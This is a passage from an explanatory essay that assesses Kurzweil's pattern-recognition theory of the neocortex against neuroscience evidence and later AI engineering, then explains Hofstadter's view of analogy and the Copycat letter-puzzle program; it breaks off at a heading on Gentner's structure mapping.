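Kurzweil estimates that the human neocortex has about 500,000 cortical columns, each about half a millimetre wide and a little over two millimetres long. He puts about 60,000 neurons in each column and 100 in each recogniser. The rest is arithmetic:

500,000 columns × 60,000 neurons = 30 billion neurons

30 billion neurons ÷ 100 neurons per recogniser = 300 million recognisers

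In the 2014 talk Kurzweil said he had "actually counted these modules", but the figure comes from dividing the total number of neurons by the number in each recogniser, so it is only as accurate as those two numbers. If each recogniser had 200 neurons, there would be 150 million recognisers. An anatomist could not settle the number just by looking for the edges of modules, because Kurzweil thinks neighbouring recognisers are interwoven, with no physical boundary between them.

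In Kurzweil's theory, the brain can use many recognisers for the same pattern. For example, it stores the face of a loved one thousands of times. Some of these copies are identical, but most differ in lighting, expression or angle. This redundancy helps a person recognise the face in a view they have never seen, because one of the stored versions will probably be close enough.

It also uses up space quickly. If every pattern took a thousand recognisers, 300 million recognisers would hold only 300,000 patterns. Kurzweil accepts that the neocortex has a practical limit. He told O'Keefe that adults have already filled theirs and must keep forgetting things to make room for anything substantial.

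### Ordered memories and new wiring

Most people can easily recite the alphabet forwards but struggle to do it backwards. Kurzweil infers from this that the brain stores patterns as ordered lists, read in one direction. Songs seem to work similarly, as Forte Labs points out, because it is much easier to start singing at the beginning of a verse or chorus than at a random point. These observations do not settle how the brain stores patterns, because people also practise the alphabet and songs in only one direction.

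In Kurzweil's theory, the brain represents even a face, which is roughly a two-dimensional pattern, as a one-dimensional list of features. Each item on a list is a pattern with a list of its own. Brushing one's teeth, for example, includes picking up the brush, which includes many smaller movements. Thinking consists of lists triggering other lists. They may follow one another with little logic, as in a dream, or a person may step through them deliberately to solve a problem.

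A newborn has the recognisers but has not yet learned what they will recognise. When incoming signals match no stored pattern, the neocortex stores them as a new one, links it to the lower-level patterns that form its parts, and can immediately start recognising it. Learning therefore mostly changes the wiring between recognisers rather than within them.

Kurzweil thinks the brain can do this quickly because it starts life with a huge number of "connections in waiting", laid out roughly in a grid. Two modules in distant parts of the brain can link up by joining the nearest lines, much as a new apartment building connects to the city's water supply. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the usual view, that learning strengthens connections between individual neurons that fire together. Forte Labs cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who looked for groups of neurons formed this way and instead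 found small assemblies with highly predictable connections. Markram speculated that these are innate building blocks, and that people acquire memories by combining them.

### Hidden Markov models

Kurzweil proposed that a recogniser weighs its evidence much as a hidden Markov model does, a statistical method he had used successfully in speech recognition. The model infers the unobserved states behind a signal from the probability of moving from one state to another and the probability that each state produces a particular signal.

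For example, imagine a program listening to a three-sound word on a bad telephone line. It knows that the first sound was a consonant. The other two are faint, and it has to work out whether each was a consonant or a vowel. Suppose engineers have found the following from recordings (the figures are made up):

- After a consonant, the next sound is a vowel 80% of the time and a consonant 20% of the time.
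- After a vowel, the next sound is a consonant 90% of the time and a vowel 10% of the time.
- A consonant comes through faintly 60% of the time, and a vowel 40% of the time.

A faint sound on its own is slightly more likely to be a consonant, but the program evaluates the whole sequence. For each possibility, it multiplies the chance of each move by the chance that the resulting sound would be faint.

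| Second and third sounds | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel, consonant | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.173 |
| Consonant, vowel | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.038 |
| Consonant, consonant | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.014 |
| Vowel, vowel | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.013 |

The four results add up to about 0.238, and the first accounts for nearly three quarters of that. So the program picks consonant, vowel, consonant as the most likely pattern for the word. As with the smudged E, context outweighed a poor signal, since the second sound by itself seemed slightly more likely to be a consonant.

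According to *How to create a mind 7* (2012), a reader's notes on the chapter about building a mind, each state of the model corresponds to a pattern recogniser, and the probabilities of moving between states correspond to connection strengths.

In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state can contain another hidden Markov model. For example, the top level might move from word to word. When it reaches "apple", it starts a lower-level model that moves through the sounds of that word, and each sound may have its own model for shorter stretches of audio. When the lower-level model finishes, the top level moves to the next word.

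### Letting evolution choose the settings

Before such a model can learn, someone has to choose its initial settings, which Kurzweil called "God parameters". His speech-recognition system had many of them, and he used a genetic algorithm to find good values. A genetic algorithm starts with many random combinations of settings, runs the system with each, and discards the combinations that perform worst. It then mixes the remaining combinations, makes small random changes, and repeats the process for many generations. This produced improvements that Kurzweil had not expected.

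He and his colleagues then altered the model itself, for example by letting signals leak between its states. They ran the genetic algorithm again, and the leaky model predicted about as well as the original, but with completely different settings. When they gave the leaky model the original settings, its performance fell.

In the notes, the reader infers from this that a neuroscientist could find the brain's settings baffling even if its basic method were simple. Real neurons are messy, and evolution may have tuned the brain to compensate for its own leaks or even to exploit them. This possibility supports Kurzweil's view that the brain is simpler than it looks, but it also makes his theory harder to test, because he could explain away many awkward measurements as such tuning.

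Kurzweil insisted on an explicit model of the brain's algorithms, but he left part of his own system to trial and error. He chose its structure, and a genetic algorithm found settings he had not foreseen.

He also found that adding noise to the inputs during training improved learning. The noise discouraged overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the pattern they share.

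### The design for a digital neocortex

In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an article taken from the book, Kurzweil described how he would build an artificial neocortex. He would begin with hierarchical networks that had already learned to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of ordinary language. The system would then teach itself by reading.

Kurzweil expected an artificial neocortex to learn only one or two conceptual levels at a time, because each level needs a fairly stable one beneath it. It would therefore read the same documents repeatedly and gain a new level each time, as people do when they reread a difficult book. He wrote that without education, even a perfect emulation of the neocortex would do nothing useful. The designers would also need rules to limit redundancy, or common low-level patterns would take up too much memory.

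Kurzweil wanted to add several things to the system that the human brain lacks or does badly. The first was a critical-thinking module that would constantly check the system's ideas against one another. When it found a contradiction, it would look for evidence that one idea was wrong or, better, for a higher-level idea that explained both. For example, a system that had learned that a stone falls faster than a feather, and also that gravity accelerates all objects equally, could reconcile the two by learning about air resistance. Kurzweil thought that people can hold inconsistent beliefs so comfortably because they have no such module.

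Another module would keep a list of unsolved questions in every discipline and look for answers in unrelated fields. Kurzweil's own example was that gas molecules move at random, yet nearly all of them will eventually leave an open beaker. He used this to suggest how evolution, which also proceeds by undirected changes, could still move towards greater intelligence.

People seem able to step through only about four lists at once, and Kurzweil saw no reason for a machine to have the same limit. He also proposed connecting it to large databases and exact algorithms of the kind used by Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from data its staff have checked by hand. He compared this combination of pattern recognition and exact computation to a person with a computer.

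These additions are hard to reconcile with the claim that one mechanism explains thought. Bertrand du Castel objected in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind* (2015) that checking ideas for consistency and finding metaphors are ways of handling patterns, so a unified theory should not need separate modules for them.

Finally, the system would need goals. Human goals begin with pleasure and fear, which come from older parts of the brain, and the neocortex redirects these into other pursuits. A machine's designers would have to supply its goals. They could tell it to pass the Turing test, but then it would need an invented life story and would have to hide much of what it knew. Or they could tell it to make the world better, though Kurzweil asked for whom and in what way. He suggested starting its moral education with the golden rule. This is a very thin account of how to choose goals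 for a system he expected to become far more capable than unaided people.

### Why it could outgrow the human brain

Kurzweil expected a digital neocortex to match and then surpass the human one, mostly because it would be a machine. Electronic circuits are millions of times faster than biological ones, though he thought engineers would at first have to use this speed to make up for how few operations a computer can do at once. A skull has room for about 300 million recognisers, but a system running in data centres could have billions or trillions. People could back up a digital neocortex, and it could pass what it had learned to all the others in seconds, whereas each person has to learn a skill from scratch.

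Kurzweil pictured these machines as extensions of people's brains as well as rivals. In the 2013 article, he described people using extra recognisers over the internet in this way. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicted that people would add "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" and merge with AI.

Kurzweil's main argument that more recognisers would make a large difference comes from human evolution. He argues that when early humans evolved a larger neocortex, the extra quantity made language, art and science possible, so another increase should bring another leap. But this is a single precedent, and other things may have changed in our ancestors at the same time. More recognisers would also help little unless the machine could organise them into new levels. Kurzweil acknowledged that most hierarchical hidden Markov models had fairly fixed connections, and that AI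 could not yet build its own hierarchy as well as the brain does.

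## Is Kurzweil's model right about brains and machines?

Kurzweil made four claims about the neocortex that neuroscientists can check: that it is much the same throughout, that it consists of repeated modules, that it processes information in a hierarchy, and that it runs a single algorithm. These claims are separate because, for example, a uniform sheet of tissue need not divide into modules, and a hierarchy could use a different method at every level.

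### Is the neocortex uniform?

Mountcastle was broadly right that different regions of the cortex look alike, since most of the human cortex has six layers. Kurzweil also argued from cases in which one region takes over another's work. A summary of his book on the website Fourmilab mentions that, within limits, patients can recover from brain damage by using another part of the neocortex in place of the part they lost. Similarly, people blind from birth use visual cortex for language.

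Experimenters have also caused such a switch in animals. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported redirecting nerve fibres from the eyes towards the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the region to see. But the map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, so the region's own structure still had an effect.

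These cases show that the input a brain region receives strongly influences what the region does. They are weaker evidence that every region works in the same way. The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that in many famous examples, including some from blind people, the region already had the ability that blindness or injury revealed, and had not acquired a new function.

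Regions also differ measurably. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, found that the distribution of neurons divides the grey matter into two quantitatively different zones. The neuroscientist Christof Koch objected more broadly, in a review of Kurzweil's book, that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, each with its own shape, signalling and active genes, rather than billions of identical Lego blocks (excerpted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*). Neither point refutes Kurzweil, because the same mixture of cell types could recur everywhere, and two regions could run the same algorithm at different densities. But anyone who infers a common algorithm from a common appearance has to explain why the visible differences don't matter.

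### Is it built of repeated modules?

In the 1950s, Mountcastle pushed electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells along a vertical path responded to the same kind of stimulus, but when he moved the electrode sideways, the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre. He called the vertical groups columns, and according to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, he came to see them as the "elementary unit of organization" of the whole cortex. Researchers have since found modular patterns in many mammals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists examples from cats, rodents and the platypus, mostly in sensory regions but also in some that deal with movement and more abstract functions.

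On the fiftieth anniversary of Mountcastle's discovery, Horton and Adams reviewed this work in *The cortical column* (2005) and reached "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), the philosopher Philipp Haueis and the neuroscientist Daniel Margulies bring together the main objections and argue that seventy years of better methods have not solved three problems with treating the column as a building block.

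One problem is that nobody can find where a cortical column ends. Neurons' responses change abruptly from one column to the next, but stained tissue shows no matching boundaries. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, which has 80 to 100 neurons, about as many as Kurzweil's recogniser. He thought that neurons were more strongly connected within a minicolumn than between minicolumns. Yet in data that Haueis and Margulies cite from the cat's visual cortex, 90% of synapses (the junctions between neurons) connect with cells more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn.

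Many regions also lack columns. In the primary auditory cortex, maps of sound features often occupy only some of the layers. Columns also vary between animals. Rats have cells that respond to edges at particular angles but don't group them into columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, the stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other. Related monkeys with and without these columns see about equally well, which makes it unlikely that the columns produce the ability to see.

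Kurzweil has a partial defence, because he described his recognisers as interwoven, with no physical boundaries. But if they have no boundaries, he can't use Mountcastle's columns as evidence for them. Kurzweil also cited Markram's small cell assemblies, but these were found in recordings of one type of neuron in slices of young rats' cortex. That evidence is far from enough to show that the same module recurs 300 million times in a human being.

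Kurzweil's best candidate for a repeated module may be the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron. In the version drawn from the cat's visual cortex, signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, enter the fourth layer and pass up to the second and third. Those two layers exchange signals with the fifth, which sends signals to the sixth and out of the cortex. The circuit has no fixed width, so it avoids the problem of missing boundaries. But Douglas and Martin (2007), who did much to develop the idea, wrote that finding the fundamental circuit "has proved elusive". Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether all mammals share one. Even if they do, a repeated wiring plan would not be a set of separate modules that each detect one pattern.

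### Recounting the recognisers

Kurzweil got his 300 million recognisers by dividing an estimated 30 billion neurons by 100. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues published a count of the whole human brain using a method that *All brains are made of this* describes. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but spares their nuclei, and then count nuclei in samples of the resulting liquid. They found about 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex. That nearly halves Kurzweil's figure:

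16 billion neurons ÷ 100 neurons per recogniser = 160 million recognisers

The new figure is approximate too. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons from three other studies, which would mean between 102 and 210 million recognisers. Individuals varied widely, and the highest count, 32 billion, was slightly above the number Kurzweil used.

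The lower count leaves less room to store patterns. If each pattern took a thousand recognisers, Kasparov's 100,000 chess positions alone would fill more than 60% of his neocortex. The brain would therefore have to store far fewer copies of most patterns than it does of a face.

The correction affects little else. Kurzweil assumed that each recogniser has 100 neurons, so we cannot use a better neuron count to test whether recognisers exist. The correction also doesn't weaken his point that a machine could have more recognisers than a skull can hold.

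Whales may be a better test of Kurzweil's belief that having more recognisers gave humans language and science. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, note that some researchers who counted cells in thin slices estimated that whales and dolphins have more cortical neurons than people. Estimates from dissolved tissue in related animals suggest that even the largest whale brains have only a few billion. If the higher estimates were right, the number of neurons alone could not explain why humans have language and science.

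### Is processing hierarchical?

The evidence for Kurzweil's model is stronger here. In the visual system, an early region, V1, registers wavelengths and the angles of short edges, while a later region, V4, represents colours and complex shapes. Anatomists have traced connections running both up and down this sequence, which fits his view that higher levels influence what lower ones detect. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports a functional hierarchy within V1 itself, in the connections within its upper layers.

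But much of this evidence comes from vision, while Kurzweil's hierarchy extends to irony and beauty. Haueis and Margulies point out that neuroscientists use "hierarchy" in two ways. Some rank a region highly because it represents more complex information, others because it has more influence on the rest of the network. Kurzweil needs the ranking by information, and a map of connections may establish only the ranking by influence.

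His account of how the levels connect is more doubtful. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that Kurzweil relied on a study by Van Wedeen and colleagues, who found that much of the brain's wiring runs in a grid, with fibres crossing at right angles. Other researchers replied the same year that the grid was probably an artefact of the scanning method.

### Does one algorithm serve all of it?

In 1979, Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. A large team has now come close, in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse on a treadmill watched videos. They then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes for six months,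 and used software to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

The map offers Kurzweil some support. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) studied 148 neurons and 4,811 others that received signals from them. The team compared connected pairs with pairs whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other without connecting, and found that neurons that responded to similar things in the videos were more likely to be connected. This held within and between layers and regions, including for connections running back down the hierarchy.

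Ding and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on a simple classification task and found that the networks developed the same tendency. Disrupting connections between similar units hurt the networks' performance more than disrupting random connections did. So the rule may well help both machines and mice learn.

The rule only describes which neurons connect, so two circuits that both follow it could compute different things. It also fits Hebb's theory of learning, whereas Kurzweil preferred innate assemblies. The map can't settle that dispute because it records the wiring at a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the neurons' similar responses led to their connections or resulted from them.

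All the data come from the visual cortex of one mouse, and the analysis covered only excitatory neurons. The team's related studies found that inhibitory neurons choose their targets according to cell type, the kind of detail Koch thought Kurzweil had left out. Human cortex may also differ from mouse cortex. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) found that neurons made up about 60% of the cells in a mouse region and 30% in a human one, although the two regions have different functions.

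### Marcus, McGinn and the meaning of "pattern"

Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, reviewed Kurzweil's book for the *New Yorker* in 2012. He thought that little in the theory was new except its name. It resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, he said, and was even closer to the work of Jeff Hawkins. Marcus wanted to see a working computer model, and said that the many programs already built along these lines had often performed poorly. He believed that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy product of evolution, and discussed this view soon afterwards with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2012) in *Gary Marcus on AI*. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel, said that Kurzweil's idea wasn't a theory at all because nobody could test it.

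Garfinkel's objection is too strong for the claims about anatomy, some of which have done badly when tested. It is fairer as a criticism of the central idea, because Kurzweil never specified what a person could do that would show that the brain was not recognising patterns.

Marcus's evidence about machines was soon out of date. That same autumn, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a deep (many-layered) neural network whose design owed much to the neocognitron. The correct label was missing from the network's top five for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Layered pattern recognisers had needed more data and computing power. The result vindicated this broad family of designs, but not Kurzweil's version in particular.

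The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the book in 2013 for the *New York Review of Books*. Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprints a passage in which he remarks that Kurzweil's secret of thought closely resembles the word-recognition machines Kurzweil had built. McGinn mainly objected that recognising patterns belongs to perception and has nothing to do with reasoning, imagination, intention, pain or mood.

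Kurzweil can answer part of this. He described thinking as lists of patterns triggering one another without any stimulus, and he placed the origins of pleasure and fear in older parts of the brain. Du Castel extended the theory to movement by including the activation of patterns as well as their recognition. Language models are a better answer, because they learned largely by predicting text and can now solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics. Learning patterns can evidently give a machine abilities beyond perception. It does not explain why pain feels the way it does, but a superintelligence would not need to feel pain.

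But if "pattern" covers plans, jokes and proofs as well as letters, Kurzweil answers McGinn's objection by strengthening Garfinkel's. Saying that the mind handles patterns then rules out almost nothing, and the explanation has to come from the details of how it handles them.

McGinn also complained that Kurzweil wrote about neurons as if they were little people who see and recognise things. In The New York Review of Books, the neuroscientist Joe Herbert replied that groups of neurons really do recognise things, and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn answered that birds fly and wings don't. He may be right about the wording, but Kurzweil's model would make the same predictions if he wrote that a circuit "fires" instead of "recognises".

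### Hawkins's rival theory

Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded a company to study the neocortex, shares many of Kurzweil's assumptions. He too believes in a common cortical algorithm and thinks prediction is central to it. Kurzweil acknowledged the similarity but thought hierarchical hidden Markov models were better at detecting patterns.

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins proposed that each column does much more than one of Kurzweil's recognisers. It learns models of whole objects by tracking where its input comes from as the body moves. If you touch a coffee cup with one finger, the column for that fingertip detects a curved edge, which could belong to a cup or a bowl. When the finger moves and finds a handle, the column rules out the bowl. If you grasp the cup with your whole hand, several columns compare the objects that fit their input and can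 identify the cup at once. Hawkins's theory therefore relies less than Kurzweil's on a hierarchy that assembles parts into wholes.

He also gives movement a role that Kurzweil largely neglects. But the evidence Horton and Adams collected is an even bigger problem for his theory, because it makes the column the main unit of intelligence. Neither his approach nor Kurzweil's has produced a machine that rivals today's language models.

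### How the design fared as engineering

In 2012, Kurzweil was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models. The month his book appeared, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper on replacing part of those models in speech recognition. They kept the Markov model to track the order of sounds but used a deep network to identify the sound in each slice of audio. On one test of telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same training data. Engineers later built speech recognition systems without hidden Markov models.

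The older method, the hidden Markov model, stores all its information about the past in its current state. With 1,000 states, it can retain only about 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Each further bit doubles the number of states, so retaining 50 bits would take about 10^15. This is a serious limitation in following a story, which requires keeping track of who is speaking and what has already happened. Kurzweil's hierarchy would make the states easier to organise, but a hierarchy of fixed depth is still equivalent to one large Markov model. A transformer can instead use attention to access the earlier words directly.

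Today's systems do use several of Kurzweil's broad ideas. They learn from examples, and language models learn mostly by predicting. In networks that classify images, early layers typically respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. Developers also connect language models to search engines and calculators, much as he proposed.

Kurzweil's model is quite different from current networks in its details. He wanted each recogniser to detect one pattern, whereas a deep network usually spreads a concept across many units and uses each unit for many concepts. He expected a machine to learn one or two levels at a time, but engineers generally train all the layers together. In his model, the neocortex stores new patterns immediately. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, though it can use new information in the text it is given. When a transformer computes its next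 word, signals pass only upwards through the layers, so higher layers can't lower the thresholds of those below, as they can in Kurzweil's model. However, each word the transformer produces becomes input for the next.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil presents deep learning as a way to re-create the powers of the neocortex. He still describes the neocortex as a flexible hierarchy, and he names contextual memory, common sense and social interaction as the main abilities AI had yet to master. This update is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made his theory distinctive. Since the 1980s, researchers had been building layered networks that learn from examples, without 300 million recognisers or a finished account of the neocortex. The success of these networks is therefore weak evidence that Kurzweil was right about the brain.

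## Why does Hofstadter call analogy the core of thought?

Hofstadter's theory is about concepts rather than neurons, so the findings about columns and cell counts that pose problems for Kurzweil's model do not affect it. Like Kurzweil's, it belongs at Marr's middle level, the algorithm. But Kurzweil had worked on speech recognition, where a program has to identify which known word was spoken. Hofstadter was more interested in how people apply familiar concepts to things that do not quite fit them, which they do all day without noticing.

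### Using a concept as making an analogy

Psychologists have often treated analogy as a special kind of reasoning that people use to solve problems. In his 2001 essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", Hofstadter claimed instead that "analogy is everything, or very nearly so". By an analogy he means the perception of a shared essence in two things that differ on the surface. His argument runs roughly as follows:

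1. To think about a thing, a person has to bring it under some concept.
2. The thing is never exactly like the earlier ones from which the person learned the concept.
3. So the person has to match it inexactly with something already in memory.
4. Inexact matching of this kind is analogy.

Hofstadter concludes that "a concept is a package of analogies", as the word "shadow" illustrates. Its most obvious meaning is a dark patch where an object blocks the light, but people also call the desert east of Oregon's Cascade mountains a rain shadow, because the mountains keep the rain off it. After a snowfall, one could call the green circle under a tree a snow shadow. A young swimmer whose mother was an Olympian competes in her mother's shadow. Hofstadter even finds a shadow in a country's population after a war, when so many people have died that births stay low for decades. In most of these cases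 something blocks a flow and leaves a gap behind it, but nobody can say exactly where the ordinary meaning ends and the novel uses begin.

He applies this to far more than nouns. A teenager who says "Whatever!" has recognised a kind of situation in which two people disagree and one would rather drop the subject. Someone who uses the proverb about the pot calling the kettle black has likewise matched a quarrel between two people with the situation the proverb describes.

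In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), Hofstadter and the French psychologist Emmanuel Sander described how a concept can grow from a single case. A small child at first uses "Mummy" for one person. In the park he sees a woman looking after another child, and recognises that she is to that child what Mummy is to him. The concept spreads to everybody's mothers, then to animals, and eventually to the mother country. Scientists extend concepts in the same way. "The Moon" was the name of one object until Galileo saw small bodies circling Jupiter in 1610, and then "moon" became the name of a kind of object.

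Concepts also grow by chunking, which means combining small concepts into a larger one and treating it as a unit. An experienced chess player sees a few meaningful groups where a beginner sees scattered pieces. Hofstadter suspects that babies remember nothing of their lives because they have not yet built concepts large enough to hold a whole event. He thinks chunking also explains why years seem to pass faster as people age, since their chunks get larger and a year contains fewer of them.

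Chunking resembles Kurzweil's hierarchy, but the two accounts differ on what happens when an example fits poorly. In Kurzweil's account, a recogniser still matches an imperfect example to its fixed pattern if enough of the parts are present. In Hofstadter's, the concept itself may broaden, so that "mother" comes to include a country.

### Remindings

Some of a person's concepts have no name. As a young man, Hofstadter arranged to meet a friend in Frederikssund, a small Danish town, without fixing a place. He spent an hour or two at the far end of a very long pier, hoping his friend would spot him, rather than wandering the streets until they bumped into each other.

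About fifteen years later he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. After dozens of ordinary attempts, such as "rendlook", he had the more exciting idea of starting with "kn", where the k is silent. Just as he realised this would probably fail too, he remembered the pier, which he had hardly thought of in years. The ordinary attempts were like walking round the town, and trying "kn" was like waiting on the pier, because in both cases a romantic hope had faded.

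Hofstadter used such cases to build a general account of thinking, based on what he calls the central cognitive loop. A person retrieves a chunk from long-term memory and unpacks some of its contents. He then perceives those contents in light of whatever he has been thinking about, and this brings up another chunk. In Hofstadter's example, two people see emergency sirens attached to a church's cross. One is reminded of a hotel that stored his suitcases in its chapel, where a friend joked that they would be protected. The other thinks of the physicist Niels Bohr, who supposedly hung up a horseshoe because he had heard it worked even for people who did not believe in it.

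He also offers evidence from slips of the tongue. People say "easy-go-lucky" when "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky" both suit the person they are describing, which suggests that several concepts compete to describe a situation before the speaker is aware of any of them. Such slips are good evidence of competition, but they do not show that analogy activated each competing concept.

### Puzzles about letters

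The essay describes this idea in words, while Copycat, a program Hofstadter and Mitchell developed for letter puzzles, turns it into an explicit process. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, begin with an easy puzzle: if abc changes to abd, how would you change ijk in the same way? Almost everyone answers ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. One could defend ijd, since the last letter of abc became a d, but few people suggest it and hardly anyone prefers it.

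If the string is iijjkk, most people answer iijjll. They change both k's because the pair seems to correspond to the single c in abc. The concept "letter" has slipped to "group of letters". A slippage replaces one concept with a related one so that two situations can be matched.

People make slippages outside puzzles too. In her doctoral dissertation, *Copycat*, Mitchell (1990) asked who the First Lady of Great Britain was. The usual definition, the wife of the president, fails because Britain has no president. But if "president" slips to "prime minister" and "wife" slips to "husband", the answer at the time was Denis Thatcher.

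### How Copycat works

Copycat's permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts called the Slipnet. They include the letters, a few small numbers, "leftmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation, a number that measures how relevant the concept currently is to the problem. Activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and fades unless something renews it.

The links between concepts have lengths that change while the program runs, and a shorter link makes a slippage more likely. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between "leftmost" and "rightmost" and the link between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, both links shrink, so once the program has found one reversal in a problem, it is more likely to find another.

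Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave each concept a fixed depth, roughly how far it is from what anyone can see at a glance. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts stay active for longer and resist slipping. "Deep stuff doesn't slip in good analogies," they wrote, because situations with the same essence should differ mainly in shallow ways.

A separate area, the Workspace, holds the letters of the problem and the structures the program builds on them. A bond joins two neighbouring letters, for instance because they are the same or one follows the other in the alphabet. A set of matching bonds can become a group. A bridge joins an object in one string to its counterpart in another, and records any slippages needed to match them.

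Small pieces of code called codelets build the structures. They are held in a pool called the Coderack, and each has an urgency rating. Typically one codelet proposes a structure, another tests its strength, and a third builds it, destroying a rival structure if necessary. The early checks take little computation, so the program can look briefly at many ideas and examine only the promising ones closely. An active concept also adds codelets that search for more examples of it.

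Copycat picks the next codelet at random, with the odds weighted by urgency. Suppose one codelet with an urgency of 50 is waiting with fifty codelets that have an urgency of 5 each. The fifty have a combined urgency of 250 out of 300, so there is a five in six chance that one of them runs next. A program that always ran the most urgent codelet would run the single codelet first, and might never reach an idea supported by many codelets of low urgency.

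Copycat's randomness depends on a number called the temperature, which starts at 100, falls as the program builds strong structures that fit together, and rises when they break. Suppose one object in the Workspace is twice as salient (deserving of attention) as another. At a middling temperature, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it, a probability of 67%. At a high temperature the probability might be only 54%, and at a low one 94% (the last two figures are made up). Copycat therefore explores widely while it has few strong structures, and becomes more decisive as a consistent interpretation emerges.

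### From xyz to wyz

The best-known puzzle for Copycat is this: if abc changes to abd, what does xyz become? A run that finds the most admired answer goes roughly like this:

1. Codelets bond the letters of abc in alphabetical order and make them a group. They do the same with xyz. Bridges join a to x, b to y and c to z, because each pair occupies the same position. A codelet describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
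2. The program tries to apply this rule to xyz and fails, because z has no successor.
3. The failure raises the temperature. Choices become more random, and codelets break some of the existing structures.
4. A codelet now describes z as the last letter of the alphabet. Activation spreads to the related concept "first", and a codelet describes a as the first letter.
5. A codelet builds a bridge between a and z. This requires "first" to slip to "last" and "leftmost" to slip to "rightmost". Both are opposites, so "opposite" becomes active and its other links shrink.
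6. A bridge between c and x follows, with "rightmost" slipping to "leftmost". Codelets also reinterpret xyz from right to left, as z, y, x. "Successor" slips to "predecessor", since this string runs backwards through the alphabet.
7. The program applies the slippages to its rule, which becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The leftmost letter is x and its predecessor is w, so the answer is wyz.

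The two slippages have to happen together. If only "rightmost" slipped, the program would replace x by its successor and answer yyz. If only "successor" slipped, it would replace z by its predecessor and answer xyy. When both slip, the change at one end of the alphabet mirrors the change at the other.

Most people answer xya, treating the alphabet as a circle. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, explains that she and Hofstadter ruled out this answer because they wanted to study how people get past an impasse. She adds that many people consider wyz insightful even if they didn't think of it.

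### A thousand runs

Copycat makes so many random choices that it can give different answers to the same puzzle. Mitchell counted its answers over 1,000 runs of another puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj become? The obvious answer is mrrkkk, which replaces each letter in the last group with the next letter of the alphabet. But the groups in mrrjjj have one, two and three letters, and those lengths form a sequence just as a, b and c do. Changing the last length from three to four gives mrrjjjj.

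| Answer | Runs | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | 705 | 43 |
| mrrjjjj | 42 | 21 |
| All others | 253 | Varied |

A low final temperature means the program ended with strong structures that fitted together well. So by Copycat's measure, mrrjjjj was the better answer even though it was much rarer. People can similarly hear a solution they would not have found and see at once that it is better than theirs.

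Mitchell's record of one run shows how indirectly the program can reach the answer mrrjjjj. The temperature fell from 100 to 53 as codelets grouped the letters. It then rose to 58 when a worse rule, "replace the rightmost letter by d", replaced the program's rule by chance. The better rule was later restored. A codelet then took the unlikely step of making the single m into a group, which let the program describe all three groups by their lengths. By the end the temperature was 11.

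Within its small domain, Copycat comes close to the kind of theory that critics of early forecasts ask for, because anyone can trace a good or bad answer to particular concepts, slippages and random choices. But Hofstadter and Mitchell chose the depth of every concept by hand, and those choices strongly influence which answers the program rates as good.

### Gentner's structure mapping

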